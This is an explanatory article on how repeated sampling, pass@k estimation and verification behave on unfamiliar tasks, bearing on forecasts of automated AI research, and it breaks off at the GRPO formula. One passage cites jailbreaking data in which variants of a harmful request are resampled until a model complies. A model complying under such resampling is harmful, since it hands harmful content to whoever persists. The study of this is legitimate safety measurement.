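# How repeated sampling and self-verification hold up on unfamiliar tasks, and what that means for automated AI research

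## Sampling, checking and revising, and what counts as an unfamiliar task

A large language model is a program that writes text one piece at a time, drawing each piece at random from probabilities it computes from the text so far. Two runs on the same question can therefore produce different answers. In repeated sampling, someone runs the model on the same problem many times, then picks an answer by choosing the most common one or by checking the attempts. Many systems also have the model rewrite faulty attempts. Researchers call these methods test-time scaling because they use extra computation to answer a question rather than to train the model.

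Researchers developed these methods on mathematics and programming problems, where training material is plentiful. The methods may work differently in research, where problems are new almost by definition. Forecasts in which AI systems take over AI research assume that models can handle new problems. Sampling, checking and revising could each work or fail on such problems for different reasons, so this section first considers them separately.

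### Ten attempts at one problem

Suppose we ask a model ten times for the largest whole number that divides both 1,001 and 1,547, and it answers 91 six times, 13 three times and 17 once. The correct answer is 91.

Each run is a sample, meaning one complete attempt. The success rate, p, is the probability that a single sample is correct, and is roughly 0.6 based on these ten samples. Selection means choosing which answer to return. The simplest method is a vote, or self-consistency, which returns the model's most frequent answer, in this case 91. A vote doesn't require judging any particular answer, but it can't return a less frequent answer even when that answer is correct.

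The alternative is a verifier, which is anything that accepts, rejects or scores an attempt, such as a test suite, a proof checker, a language model or a person. For example, a short program could divide 1,001 and 1,547 by each candidate and accept the candidate if neither division leaves a remainder. That program rejects 17 and accepts 91, but it also accepts 13, which divides both numbers but is not their largest common divisor. Two rates describe a verifier like this. The true-accept rate, t, is the share of correct attempts it accepts, here six out of six. The false-accept rate, f, is the share of incorrect attempts it accepts, here three out of four. Also checking that the two quotients share no factor greater than 1 would reduce f to zero, because dividing by 13 gives 77 and 119, which share a factor of 7, while dividing by 91 gives 11 and 17, which share none. Some verifiers give a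 score instead of a yes or no, and drawing n samples and returning the one with the highest score is called best-of-n.

Self-verification means the model judges its own attempt, and self-correction means it revises one. Self-correction depends heavily on where the information comes from. If the program reports that 77 and 119 still share a factor of 7, the model can multiply 13 by 7 to get the answer. If the user only asks the model to look again, the model gets no new outside information, and researchers call the self-correction intrinsic.

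Studies of repeated sampling also routinely report pass@k, or coverage, which is the probability that at least one of k samples is correct, averaged over a set of problems. For example, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's pass@1 was 88.0% and its pass@4 was 99.2% on SRE-Bench, a test of working out a program's logic without its source code. Coverage assumes that someone can recognise a correct sample, so a user benefits from the higher figure only if they can tell which of the four attempts to keep. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats producing a correct sample and finding it among the others as separate problems.

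### Why labs pay for extra attempts

Repeated sampling is appealing partly because of its price. Training a better model is slow and expensive, while extra samples cost money only on the problems that need them and can run in parallel. Using 2024 models, Brown and colleagues fixed more software bugs with five attempts from a cheap model than with one attempt from either of two stronger models, for less than a third of the money.

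Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so a system can make many wrong attempts before it reaches an answer. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, Aletheia, does this. A generator writes a candidate solution, and a verifier, working in ordinary language, looks for flaws. If the solution is sound, it becomes the final answer. If it has small faults, a reviser edits it and returns it to the verifier. If it has a fatal flaw, the generator starts again. The agent can also report that it has failed, which the researchers using it found saved them time.

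One model can fill all of these roles. In Cheng (2026), *MaxProof*, a single model from the company MiniMax writes, checks, repairs and ranks proofs, and a knockout tournament among the remaining proofs decides which one to return. This requires only one model, but a gap in its training could weaken every step at once.

Labs also train models on the results of sampling and checking. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model makes many attempts at practice problems, an automatic checker grades them, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. When judging whether a task is unfamiliar to a model, these practice problems count as much as the text it was trained on.

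### Unlike the training data, but in what way?

Machine-learning researchers call an input out-of-distribution when it comes from a different source, or follows a different pattern, than the training examples. The term is easy to apply when the training set is small. For an image classifier trained only on daytime photographs, for example, photographs taken at night are out-of-distribution. It is much harder to apply to a model whose training text covers a large part of what people have put online. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) acknowledges this difficulty and begins by working around it. Its experiments train a small model from scratch on simple machine-written stories with essentially no spelling mistakes, then introduce some. This ensures that the mistakes are new to the model, but the result is for a toy model.

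*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) offers the most useful way to classify unfamiliar reasoning problems, adapted from Margaret Boden's work on creativity in cognitive science. Its benchmark pairs training problems with test problems that differ from them in one of three ways.

A test problem can be a larger instance of a known type. For example, a model trained to count the rectangles that fit inside a regular octagon, with each rectangle's sides lying along the octagon's sides or diagonals, can be tested on a figure with twelve sides.

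An unfamiliar task can combine skills that the model practised separately. For example, the model is trained to find the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and to factorise polynomials, then tested on finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.

An unfamiliar task may instead need a different method from the one that worked in training. In training, the model counts the five-letter words that can be spelled with three c's, two a's and two t's, and working through the cases by number of c's is enough. In the test, it must count the words of length n that can be spelled with n−1 copies each of three letters. The number of cases now grows with n, so it is quicker to count all 3ⁿ strings of n letters and subtract the three that use a single letter n times, which gives 3ⁿ − 3.

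*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) divides unfamiliarity differently, into changes of task, length and format, so a problem that differs only in format also counts as unfamiliar. The categories in the OMEGA scheme can be hard to tell apart, because whether a problem needs a "different" method depends on which methods the model practised in training, and for a commercial model nobody outside the company knows that.

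### Stand-ins for novelty

That secrecy is well documented. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen AI developers on how much they disclose. The average was about 41 out of 100, and training data was among the most opaque topics. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results on. Researchers who want to study unfamiliar tasks therefore have to use substitutes, each of which has a weakness.

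Some studies generate their own problems. Sun and colleagues wrote 40 templates, gave each a numerical measure of complexity, trained models on problems below a cutoff and tested them on problems above it. This gives the experimenters about as much control as possible over the gap between training and test, but only for the training they did themselves. The models they started from had already been trained, and that earlier training could have included any of the methods tested.

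Other evaluations use dates to decide what counts as unfamiliar. For one evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used only software vulnerabilities from the previous three months, out of concern that older ones might have affected the results. Mathematicians have gone further and used problems whose solutions nobody had published. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released ten questions from their own research in *First Proof* and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) also checked candidate problems against existing work, and dropped two because an answer followed quickly from results already in the literature. Even so, one problem that passed the screening closely resembled a problem its contributor had already published, and three AI systems solved it by adapting the earlier proof.

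A third approach is to test the model in a setting with little or no public record, such as a made-up game or a very obscure programming language. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) uses five languages that people designed as curiosities. Sharma and Chopra counted 684,596 public repositories labelled as Python on the code-hosting site GitHub, 2,028 labelled as Brainfuck and 11 labelled as Shakespeare, a language whose programs take the form of a play. A program in any of the five languages can in principle solve any problem that a Python program can. But Sharma and Chopra concede that the languages are also awkward on purpose. Brainfuck has eight commands and a strip of memory cells, and even a programmer with the manual open would work slowly in it.

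The last kind of unfamiliar task is an unpublished research question. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a "shadow evaluation", in which an AI agent gets the central question of a paper that is not yet public, and the paper's own authors grade what the agent produces. This comes closest to what forecasters care about, but it is slow and needs willing experts. The study covered only two papers, and the graders knew that they were reading a machine's work and already had a favourite way of answering the question.

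### Three properties that often travel together

The problem with Brainfuck also arises with other tasks. A task can be unfamiliar, hard, or without a reliable check, and each property can occur without the others. Research problems tend to have all three, which makes it easy to blame unfamiliarity for a failure that had another cause.

An unfamiliar task can still be easy to solve and check. For example, if someone made up a board game this morning with three short rules, it would appear in no training text, but a child could find a legal move and a few lines of code could confirm it.

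Finding the two large primes whose product is a given 250-digit number is hard because the known methods need an enormous amount of computation. Textbooks describe the task and the methods at length, and anyone can check an answer with a single multiplication.

A task can be familiar and easy but lack a reliable check. Writing a warm thank-you note to a colleague is one example, because no test separates good notes from mediocre ones, and two sensible people may well prefer different notes.

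The lack of a check is a serious problem for research. Kirgis and colleagues note that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, twice sent the same papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject. A system that generates a hundred candidate papers and wants to keep the best one currently has no way to choose that is much more reliable than peer review.

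An extremely difficult task can still have an excellent check. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, relays the news that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a program can check step by step, so nobody has to read every line to trust the proof, but someone does have to confirm that the statement at the top is the right one.

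For any study of "novel" tasks, it matters which of the three properties its designers varied and which they held fixed. Swapping the octagon for a twelve-sided figure makes the problem both less familiar and harder. EsoLang-Bench changes familiarity and difficulty but keeps a reliable check, since a program either produces the right output or does not. A shadow evaluation raises all three together. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) makes one of the neater attempts to isolate familiarity, by having a model rewrite a puzzle in a new setting while keeping its logic and answer. But the procedure discards any rewrite that the same model then fails to solve, so the surviving puzzles lean towards ones that a strong model can solve.

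### Two problems to carry forward

A hypothetical model might have a success rate of p = 0.5 on a familiar problem and p = 0.01 on an unfamiliar one. A hundred samples for each problem should contain about 50 correct answers to the familiar one and about one to the unfamiliar one. More than a third of the time, the hundred samples for the unfamiliar problem will contain no correct answers.

The arithmetic is the same whatever made p low, so a measured success rate of 0.01 is not in itself evidence that a problem is unfamiliar. The problem could simply be difficult. The value of p also doesn't determine how well a verifier will do. A proof checker applies the same rules to familiar and unfamiliar problems, but a language model acting as judge may have the same gap in its training as the model that wrote the attempts. In that case, t and f could get worse on the unfamiliar problem, where 99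 of the 100 attempts are likely to be wrong.

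## How the chance of at least one correct answer grows with more samples

### One problem at a time

Take the two hypothetical problems again, the familiar one with a success rate of p = 0.5 and the unfamiliar one with p = 0.01. A single sample fails with probability 1 − p. If the samples are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one is correct is

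pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each sample has a 50% chance of being correct, ten independent samples have a 99.9% chance of including at least one correct answer. On an unfamiliar problem where each sample has a 1% chance of being correct, the chance of at least one correct answer is 9.6% with ten samples and 63% with a hundred. Reaching 99.9% would take 688 samples.

On any single problem, the chance that every sample is wrong falls exponentially with the number of samples, so halving it always takes the same number of extra samples. If each sample has a probability p = 0.01 of being correct, halving takes 69 more samples, whether the run has already made a hundred attempts or a thousand.

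The formula assumes that p stays the same from one attempt to the next, which is reasonable when someone reruns one model with the same prompt and settings. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, tested this assumption on a log in which a small Llama model attempted 500 mathematics problems 256 times in each of five sessions. A problem's success rate varied between sessions by little more than chance would produce. The formula does not cover a system that reads its earlier failures before trying again, because p then changes during the run.

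A benchmark's coverage is the average of the coverage on each problem. When problems differ in difficulty, applying the formula to the mean success rate overestimates coverage for any number of samples above one. For a benchmark of these two problems, the mean success rate is 0.255, and the formula predicts 95% coverage after ten samples. The actual coverage is the average of 99.9% and 9.6%, which is 55%. The prediction is too high because extra samples on the easy problem are mostly wasted, and the formula applied to the mean doesn't account for this.

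### Estimating pass@k from a run

Evaluators don't know p exactly, so they draw n samples on a problem and count the correct ones, c. The obvious method, using c/n in place of p, gives estimates that are too low on average. If an evaluator draws ten samples on the p = 0.01 problem to estimate pass@10, about nine times in ten no sample is correct and the estimate is zero. When exactly one is correct, c/n is 0.1 and the formula gives 65%. Over many repetitions the estimates average 6.3%, while the true value is 9.6%.

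The standard estimator counts groups of samples instead:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of possible groups of k samples that contain no correct answer. In the earlier example about common divisors, six of the ten samples were correct and four were wrong. Of the 45 possible pairs, 6 contain two wrong answers, so the estimate of pass@2 is 39/45, or 87%.

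Each group of k samples is equivalent to k independent attempts, so the estimator is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. Checking only whether the first k samples include a correct answer would also give an unbiased estimate, but using every group makes much fuller use of the same data. Mark Chen and colleagues introduced the estimator in 2021 for models that write code, and Brown and colleagues adopted it to reduce the noise in their coverage figures. The estimator works only when k is no larger than n, because a group of k can't be drawn from fewer than k samples.

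### Ten thousand attempts per problem

The models that Brown and colleagues tested in 2024 are far weaker than current ones, but later work on coverage still relies on their data because they drew so many samples and published the results. They collected 10,000 attempts per problem on four sets: 128 grade-school word problems from GSM8K, 128 harder ones from MATH, 130 mathematical statements to prove in Lean, and 140 programming-contest problems from CodeContests. On a fifth task, SWE-bench Lite, the model has to fix a reported bug in a real software project. They stopped at 250 attempts per problem there because each attempt is a long exchange with software tools.

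Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose on all five benchmarks. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time reached 43%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct covered 82.9% of the MATH problems with 100 samples and 98.4% with 10,000, although voting or a scoring model selected a correct answer for far fewer problems. Some very small models had the largest proportional gains. Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests, and Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH.

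The Pythia result may partly reflect lucky guesses. On MATH and GSM8K, a sample counts as correct if its final answer matches the key, so a weak model with 10,000 tries can guess the answer when it is a small whole number. To check for this, Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct GSM8K answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. More than 90% of it was sound, and most of it was sound even on problems the model rarely got right. But they reported no such check for Pythia on MATH.

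The one conspicuous failure was on CodeContests, where all eight Pythia models scored zero even with 10,000 samples per problem. Brown and colleagues suspected that Pythia's training data contained less code.

They also found that the formula log c ≈ a·k^b, where c is coverage and k is the number of samples, fitted the curves for most combinations of model and task, with a and b chosen separately for each. The fit was noticeably bad for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the Lean proofs. Within a family of models, the curves had much the same shape when they plotted k on a logarithmic scale, but a weaker model's curve sat further to the right. If one model needs ten times as many samples to raise coverage from 30% to 60%, a smaller model in the same family also needs about ten times as many, but starts from a larger number.

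### Why a benchmark's curve is slower than its problems' curves

The chance that every sample fails on a single problem falls exponentially with more samples, so it is puzzling that coverage of a whole benchmark can still be rising slowly after thousands of them. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) first checked whether individual problems follow the formula. They used the Pythia results on MATH and data on jailbreaking, in which someone tries many variants of a harmful request until a model complies. Failure fell exponentially on each problem and each request, and the slow curve appeared only when they averaged across them.

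Problems with very low success rates explain this pattern. After k samples, a model has almost certainly solved the problems whose success rate p is well above 1/k and missed those whose p is well below it. The miss rate (the share of problems that still have no correct sample) is therefore roughly the share with p below 1/k. Going from 100 samples to 1,000 mostly adds solutions to problems with success rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, so the gain depends on how many such problems the benchmark contains.

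Schaeffer and colleagues showed that if the density of success rates p near zero behaves like p^(α − 1), for some positive α, then the miss rate after k samples eventually falls like k^(−α), which is a power law. Under mild conditions, a power-law miss rate also implies that kind of density near zero. One exception in the jailbreaking data fits the theory well. Llama 3 8B complied with all 159 harmful requests within the sampling budget. With no group of nearly impossible requests to slow the decline, its average miss rate fell faster than any power law.

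The Beta distribution gives a case that can be worked out exactly. It describes quantities between 0 and 1, has two parameters, α and β, and has a mean of α/(α + β). Its density is

p^(α − 1) (1 − p)^(β − 1) / B(α, β)

where B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. A smaller α puts more of the problems close to p = 0. To find the miss rate, we average (1 − p)^k over this distribution. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^k only raises the exponent of (1 − p) from β − 1 to β + k − 1, so the integral has the same form as before:

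miss rate = B(α, β + k) / B(α, β) = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + k) / Γ(α + β + k)]

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. The first bracket does not depend on k, and the second is close to k^(−α) for large k, so the miss rate falls roughly in proportion to k^(−α).

When the miss rate falls as k^(−α), where k is the number of samples, halving it requires multiplying k by 2^(1/α). That means twice as many samples at α = 1, 4 times as many at α = 0.5, and 32 times as many at α = 0.2. Cutting the miss rate to a quarter at α = 0.2 would take 1,024 times as many. On a single problem, each halving instead takes a fixed number of additional samples.

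If success rates across problems follow a Beta(1, 9) distribution, they average 10%, and the chance that all k samples are wrong is 9/(9 + k). At 100 samples, this miss rate is about 8%, so coverage is about 92%. If every problem had a success rate of exactly 10%, the miss rate would be about 3 in 100,000.

A benchmark's success rates need not follow a Beta distribution or have a power-law tail. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the pattern turns up so often because designers deliberately choose problems with a spread of difficulty, and because researchers are more likely to pay attention to a clean power law than to a messy curve. Success rates on research questions that people chose because they wanted the answers might have quite a different tail.

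### Problems that no number of samples will solve

Under a Beta distribution, enough samples would eventually solve every problem. Bay and Yearick also allow for a share of problems, π0, that the model never solves. Coverage is then

(1 − π0) × (1 − miss rate on the remaining problems)

If the model has no chance of solving 40% of problems and its per-sample success rates on the rest follow a Beta(1, 9) distribution, coverage at 100 samples is 0.6 × 100/109, or 55%, and no number of samples can raise it above 60%.

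In theory, a success rate of exactly zero should be rare. Brown and colleagues point out that a model that gives every possible text some probability would solve every problem if it had unlimited samples. In practice, limits on sampling can rule out correct answers. They capped Lean proofs at 200 tokens (a token is a short piece of text), so the model could not prove a theorem that had no proof that short. On CodeContests they also used a common setting that discards the least likely continuations at each step, which can make a correct program impossible to generate.

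The answer key can also be wrong. Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed one GSM8K problem in all 10,000 attempts. The problem asked for a gambler's average loss over three horse races, and the key listed $3 instead of the correct $3.50. A success rate of one in a trillion differs in principle from any of these cases, but in practice the results would look the same.

Unfamiliarity could affect coverage by thickening the tail of very low success rates or by raising π0. It might also divide every success rate by roughly the same factor, which would shift the curve to the right without changing its shape much, as happens with a weaker model from the same family. A thicker tail and a higher π0 can be hard to tell apart, as these invented benchmarks show:

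| Success rates | 1 sample | 10 samples | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 53% | 92% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Thicker tail: Beta(0.2, 1.8) | 10% | 34% | 57% | 73% | 83% |
| Beta(1, 9) with 40% out of reach | 6% | 32% | 55% | 59.5% | 59.9% |

An evaluator who stopped at 100 samples would see coverage of 57% with the thicker tail and 55% with the out-of-reach problems. By 10,000 samples, coverage is 83% and 60%, respectively. More samples still help with the thicker tail, though it takes many more of them. For problems that are out of reach, the only options are to change the model, the set-up or the problem.

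A finite run with no successes can't show whether the success rate is zero or just very small. A problem with a success rate of 1/10,000 produces no correct sample in 10,000 attempts about 37% of the time. As a rule of thumb, seeing no successes in n attempts rules out success rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. Pythia's zeros on CodeContests could therefore reflect either an inability to write such programs or success rates too small for 10,000 attempts to reveal.

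Published numbers depend on whether problems the model never solved are given a success rate of zero or a very small positive one. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, reanalysed the Brown data and found that Llama-3-70B-Instruct never solved 87 of the 140 CodeContests problems. The miss rate at 1,000 samples is 71.3% if those problems have p = 0, but 67.8% under a standard statistical correction that gives each of them a very small positive success rate.

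### Extrapolating beyond the samples drawn

Measuring pass@1,000 directly on 100 problems takes at least 100,000 samples, so evaluators would like to forecast it from a smaller run. They often estimate pass@k for small k, fit a straight line on logarithmic axes and extend it.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain why this often goes wrong. The points on the line all come from the same samples and have errors of different sizes, but ordinary line-fitting treats them as separate measurements with equal errors. The power law may also not hold yet at the values of k that were sampled. If the miss rate is the sum of a large term that falls quickly and a small term that falls slowly, a short run mostly shows the quick fall, but the slow term determines the miss rate at large k. Some of the fitted lines predicted success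 rates above 100%.

Their alternative is to fit a Beta distribution directly to the number of successes on each problem. They also give each new sample to the problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties by fewest attempts, because easy problems reveal little about coverage at large k. They forecast pass@k for k up to 1,000 from budgets averaging 1 to 100 samples per problem, and compared the forecasts with results from 10,000 samples per problem. Their method came closest on MATH, CodeContests and a set of harmful requests.

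That is good evidence for the method on those benchmarks, but it depends on an assumption that matters a great deal for unfamiliar tasks. Kazdan and colleagues assume every success rate lies strictly between 0 and 1. This sets π0 to zero, so their forecast always approaches 100% as the number of samples grows. They acknowledge that their data could not resolve success rates below 1 in 10,000. They also note that the fitted curve may not match the true pass@k even with unlimited sampling, because real success rates may not follow a Beta distribution.

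In September 2026, Singh and Singh proved that an evaluation with n samples per problem generally can't determine pass@k for k larger than n, whichever curve is fitted. Such an evaluation records how many problems had 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n correct samples. Those counts determine the averages of p, p², p³ and so on up to pⁿ (the first n moments of the distribution of p), and they contain no further information about the distribution. The miss rate at k samples is the average of (1 − p)^k, which expands into terms up to p^k. If k is at most n, the counts determine every term. If k is larger, they generally leave a range of possible values for pass@k.

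Suppose a model makes one attempt at each problem (n = 1) and gets 10% right. It might have a probability p = 0.1 of solving every problem, so 100 samples per problem would solve nearly all of them. Or it might always solve a tenth of the problems and never solve the rest, so coverage would stay at 10% however many samples it drew. Even a million more problems with one attempt each would not distinguish these cases. A second attempt at each problem would, because in the second case the two attempts would always both succeed or both fail.

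That example is also one of the exceptions to the theorem. If the two attempts agreed on every problem in an unlimited supply, every success rate would have to be 0 or 1, and pass@k would be known for every k. But usually some ambiguity remains even for large n. Singh and Singh constructed two distributions of success rates that give identical counts with 64 samples per problem. The miss rate falls like 1/k in one and eventually falls exponentially in the other.

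How much this matters in practice varies. Singh and Singh used the 10,000-sample data to calculate how precisely a smaller evaluation could determine pass@1,000, given unlimited similar problems. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, the full data put coverage at 93.3%, while 16 samples per problem would have narrowed it only to between 83.2% and 99.9%. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct on CodeContests, the full data gave 29%, and 16 samples gave a range of 22% to 50%. With 64 samples per problem, the range was a fraction of a percentage point wide in all four cases they studied.

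The 64-sample result is more encouraging than one might expect from the theorem. However, real benchmarks have a limited number of problems, and with only a hundred or so, the counts are noisy. Singh and Singh also calculated a cruder range that is valid for a limited number of problems, and it was wide in all four cases.

They also tested Beta forecasts on the same data, and the forecast for GSM8K was far too optimistic. Llama-3-70B-Instruct had a success rate of 13 in 10,000 on one problem and above 20% on all the others. A Beta distribution fitted to the 64-sample counts predicted a miss rate of 1 in 100,000 at 1,000 samples, while the full data implied about 2 in 1,000. The distribution was smooth and fitted mostly to easy problems, so it gave almost no probability to such a hard problem. In the other three cases the forecasts were too pessimistic, predicting miss rates 6% to 43% higher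 than the full data implied.

An extrapolated coverage curve therefore depends partly on the data and partly on an assumption about problems the model has rarely or never solved. Singh and Singh recommend reporting direct estimates only for k up to n. For larger k, they recommend giving the range of values compatible with the data alongside any forecast. The assumption is easier to defend for another set of competition problems than for tasks where the model may lack a necessary skill, because its success rates could plausibly be at or near zero on a group of those tasks.

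Low coverage makes the problem worse. If an evaluator knows only the miss rate after n samples, the miss rate after a larger number of samples, k, could be as high as that same rate or as low as that rate raised to the power k/n. GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% of SRE-Bench within four attempts, so its coverage at 100 attempts must be between 99.2% and 100%. But if a model solved 20% of a set of unfamiliar tasks within four attempts, its coverage at 100 attempts could be anywhere from 20% to 99.6%. Knowing how many of the four attempts succeeded on each task would narrow that range. More attempts per task would narrow it further, but they are expensive on research tasks that take an agent hours.

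## What happens to repeated sampling when problems are unfamiliar

Most of the coverage curves so far came from school mathematics and programming contests, which are among the most familiar problems for a language model. Whether extra samples help less on unfamiliar problems depends on which factors stay fixed in the comparison.

Unfamiliarity could lower success rates overall or change how they vary across problems. To test whether it lowers them, researchers need to compare familiar and unfamiliar problems that require similar work. Testing whether it changes how they vary requires matching the two groups on pass@1 and then comparing them at larger k, where the Beta examples diverged.

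Most experiments do neither. Many of them make problems longer, which changes familiarity and difficulty together.

### Longer problems

Sun and colleagues first tested four reasoning models on OMEGA without training them further. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer. The four were DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini, all from early 2025. Each model attempted 100 problems at each level of complexity, which means, for example, the number of letters in a counting puzzle or the size of a matrix. Accuracy was close to 100% at the lowest levels, fell steadily and approached zero at the highest.

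They also drew up to 32 samples per problem on some families. In one, the model has to count the ways to distribute letters, say three s's, two g's and two j's, among identical containers that hold three, two and two letters. Coverage climbed towards 100% at low complexity but was still zero at level 6. The chart's caption names a polygon puzzle instead, so it's not certain which family these numbers describe. A standard algorithm solves one of the level 6 letter puzzles by tracking 36 intermediate states, so the puzzles weren't too big to work through.

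Sun and colleagues speculate that more samples would not have helped, but their data don't show whether this is true. If all 32 attempts at a problem fail, the success rate on that problem is below about 9%, with 95% confidence. If this test also used 100 problems per level, 3,200 failures would put the average success rate below about 0.1%. A model that succeeds once in 2,000 attempts would fit those results, yet it would solve about 39% of the problems if given 1,000 samples on each.

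Their analysis of DeepSeek-R1's working gives some idea of which errors a rerun might fix. In about 38% of wrong responses at the lowest level, the model had reached the correct answer and then changed it. Another sample may well avoid that mistake. On problems about the rank of a matrix, the share of the working that went into actual calculation fell from about 65% at level 1 to below 40% at level 7, and guesses took its place, even though the calculations that remained were more accurate. If a model takes the same shortcut nearly every time, 30 more samples are mostly 30 more guesses. (For matrix rank, guessing could even flatter pass@k, because the answer is a small whole number.)

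This part of OMEGA varies difficulty, since larger puzzles take more work to solve. They may also have been rarer in the four models' training data.

In *GSM-∞*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) controlled more precisely how much work each problem takes. Their program draws a random network of quantities, such as the number of penguins in a zoo and the average number of chicks per penguin, and turns it into a word problem that takes a chosen number of arithmetic operations. They tested 18 models, the strongest from early 2025. On the hardest of three problem types, accuracy first dropped below 50% at 6 operations for Llama 3.1 8B, 18 for GPT-4o and 100 for DeepSeek-R1.

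Zhou and colleagues tried repeated sampling only on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. It helped most on problems with few operations. Their summary score, the area under the curve of accuracy against number of operations, rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of samples. Each equal gain in the score therefore required multiplying the number of samples by the same factor. They present this as a limitation of repeated sampling, and I agree, but the pattern can be explained without the problems being unfamiliar.

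Suppose a model gets each operation right 90% of the time, independently, and one mistake spoils the answer. Its success rate on a problem with m operations is then 0.9^m, and coverage looks like this:

| Operations | 1 sample | 16 samples | 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 30 | 4% | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 60 | 0.2% | 3% | 37% |
| 90 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 2% |

Going from 1 sample to 16 adds 65 percentage points at 10 operations but only 3 at 60. Each sixteenfold increase lets the model solve problems about 26 operations longer at the same success rate, so the area under the curve grows with the logarithm of the number of samples, much as in GSM-∞. The measured accuracy curves are S-shaped, but they also fall roughly exponentially at the far end, so the same reasoning applies to long problems. Every problem in this example uses a skill the model has, and the longer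 ones only add more steps where it can make a mistake.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in nine models on eight kinds of task, including scheduling, mazes and the travelling salesman problem. Gains from extra computation shrank as problems got harder, but picking the best of several attempts with a perfect verifier still improved every model.

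They also reported a result closer to a familiarity effect. All nine models scored lower on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the exams from 1983 to 2024, which had been available for longer. But the 2025 set has only 30 problems, and the comparison did not control for difficulty. Any such gap has also narrowed a great deal. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of 98.3% for GPT-5.5 on the 2026 exams. The paper's own trillion-parameter model scored 93.5%, 91.6% and 92.5% on the 2024, 2025 and 2026 exams after its second stage of reinforcement learning. Unless the newest problems were in the models' training data, strong models can now solve most new AIME problems.

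### New combinations and new methods

OMEGA's fine-tuning experiments control familiarity more directly. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with RLVR on 1,000 problems for each type of test. They then measured its accuracy on new problems, both like and unlike those in training.

For larger instances, training used complexity levels 1 and 2, and testing used level 3. Logic-grid puzzles improved most, with accuracy starting at about 30% and rising by 61 percentage points on the practised levels and 53 on level 3. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. Accuracy on greatest common divisors rose only from 6% to 10% at level 3, and at level 5 it stayed at 3% even after training on levels 1 to 4.

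Training a model on two skills separately helped much less on problems that needed both skills than on problems that needed only one. Training raised accuracy on one polygon puzzle by nearly 70 points, from 13%, and accuracy on the separate skills often ended above 69%. On the combined problems, most gains were around 6 points or less. A model trained on greatest common divisors and on polynomial roots got no better at problems that combined them. The two best pairings gained 7.5 and 15 points, and replacing either skill with a related one made those gains much smaller.

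When the test problems required a different method, accuracy often stayed at zero. Accuracy rose 10 points on one family of problems, but when Sun and colleagues read the model's working, they found it was still using the old method, which was enough for the simpler test problems. On matrix rank, training raised accuracy by 56 points on the kind of problem the model had practised but lowered it by 30 points on the kind meant to need a new idea.

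The model had scored 70% on those "new idea" matrix problems before fine-tuning, so it evidently already had a usable method. Fine-tuning made it more likely to default to the old method, which is a real drawback, but the result doesn't show that the model fails when a problem requires a technique it lacks. For most of the other families, a low starting score could mean either that the model lacked the method or that the test problems were hard. For example, one training problem asks for the roots of a cubic polynomial, while its test counterpart has degree five and requires an unusual substitution.

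The fine-tuning results are also all accuracies from single attempts, which can miss gains that matter for repeated sampling. If training had raised the success rate on a combined problem from 0 to 0.5%, accuracy would barely have changed, but 1,000 samples would almost certainly include a correct one. The experiments are good evidence that a small model's practice transfers better to larger instances than to new combinations or methods, but they don't show how much coverage a large sampling budget would recover.

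### Why training skips problems a model never solves

RLVR's weak transfer is less surprising given how it turns attempts into updates. In a widely used version called GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, often 8 or 16. A checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, and the training program compares each reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation + a tiny constant)

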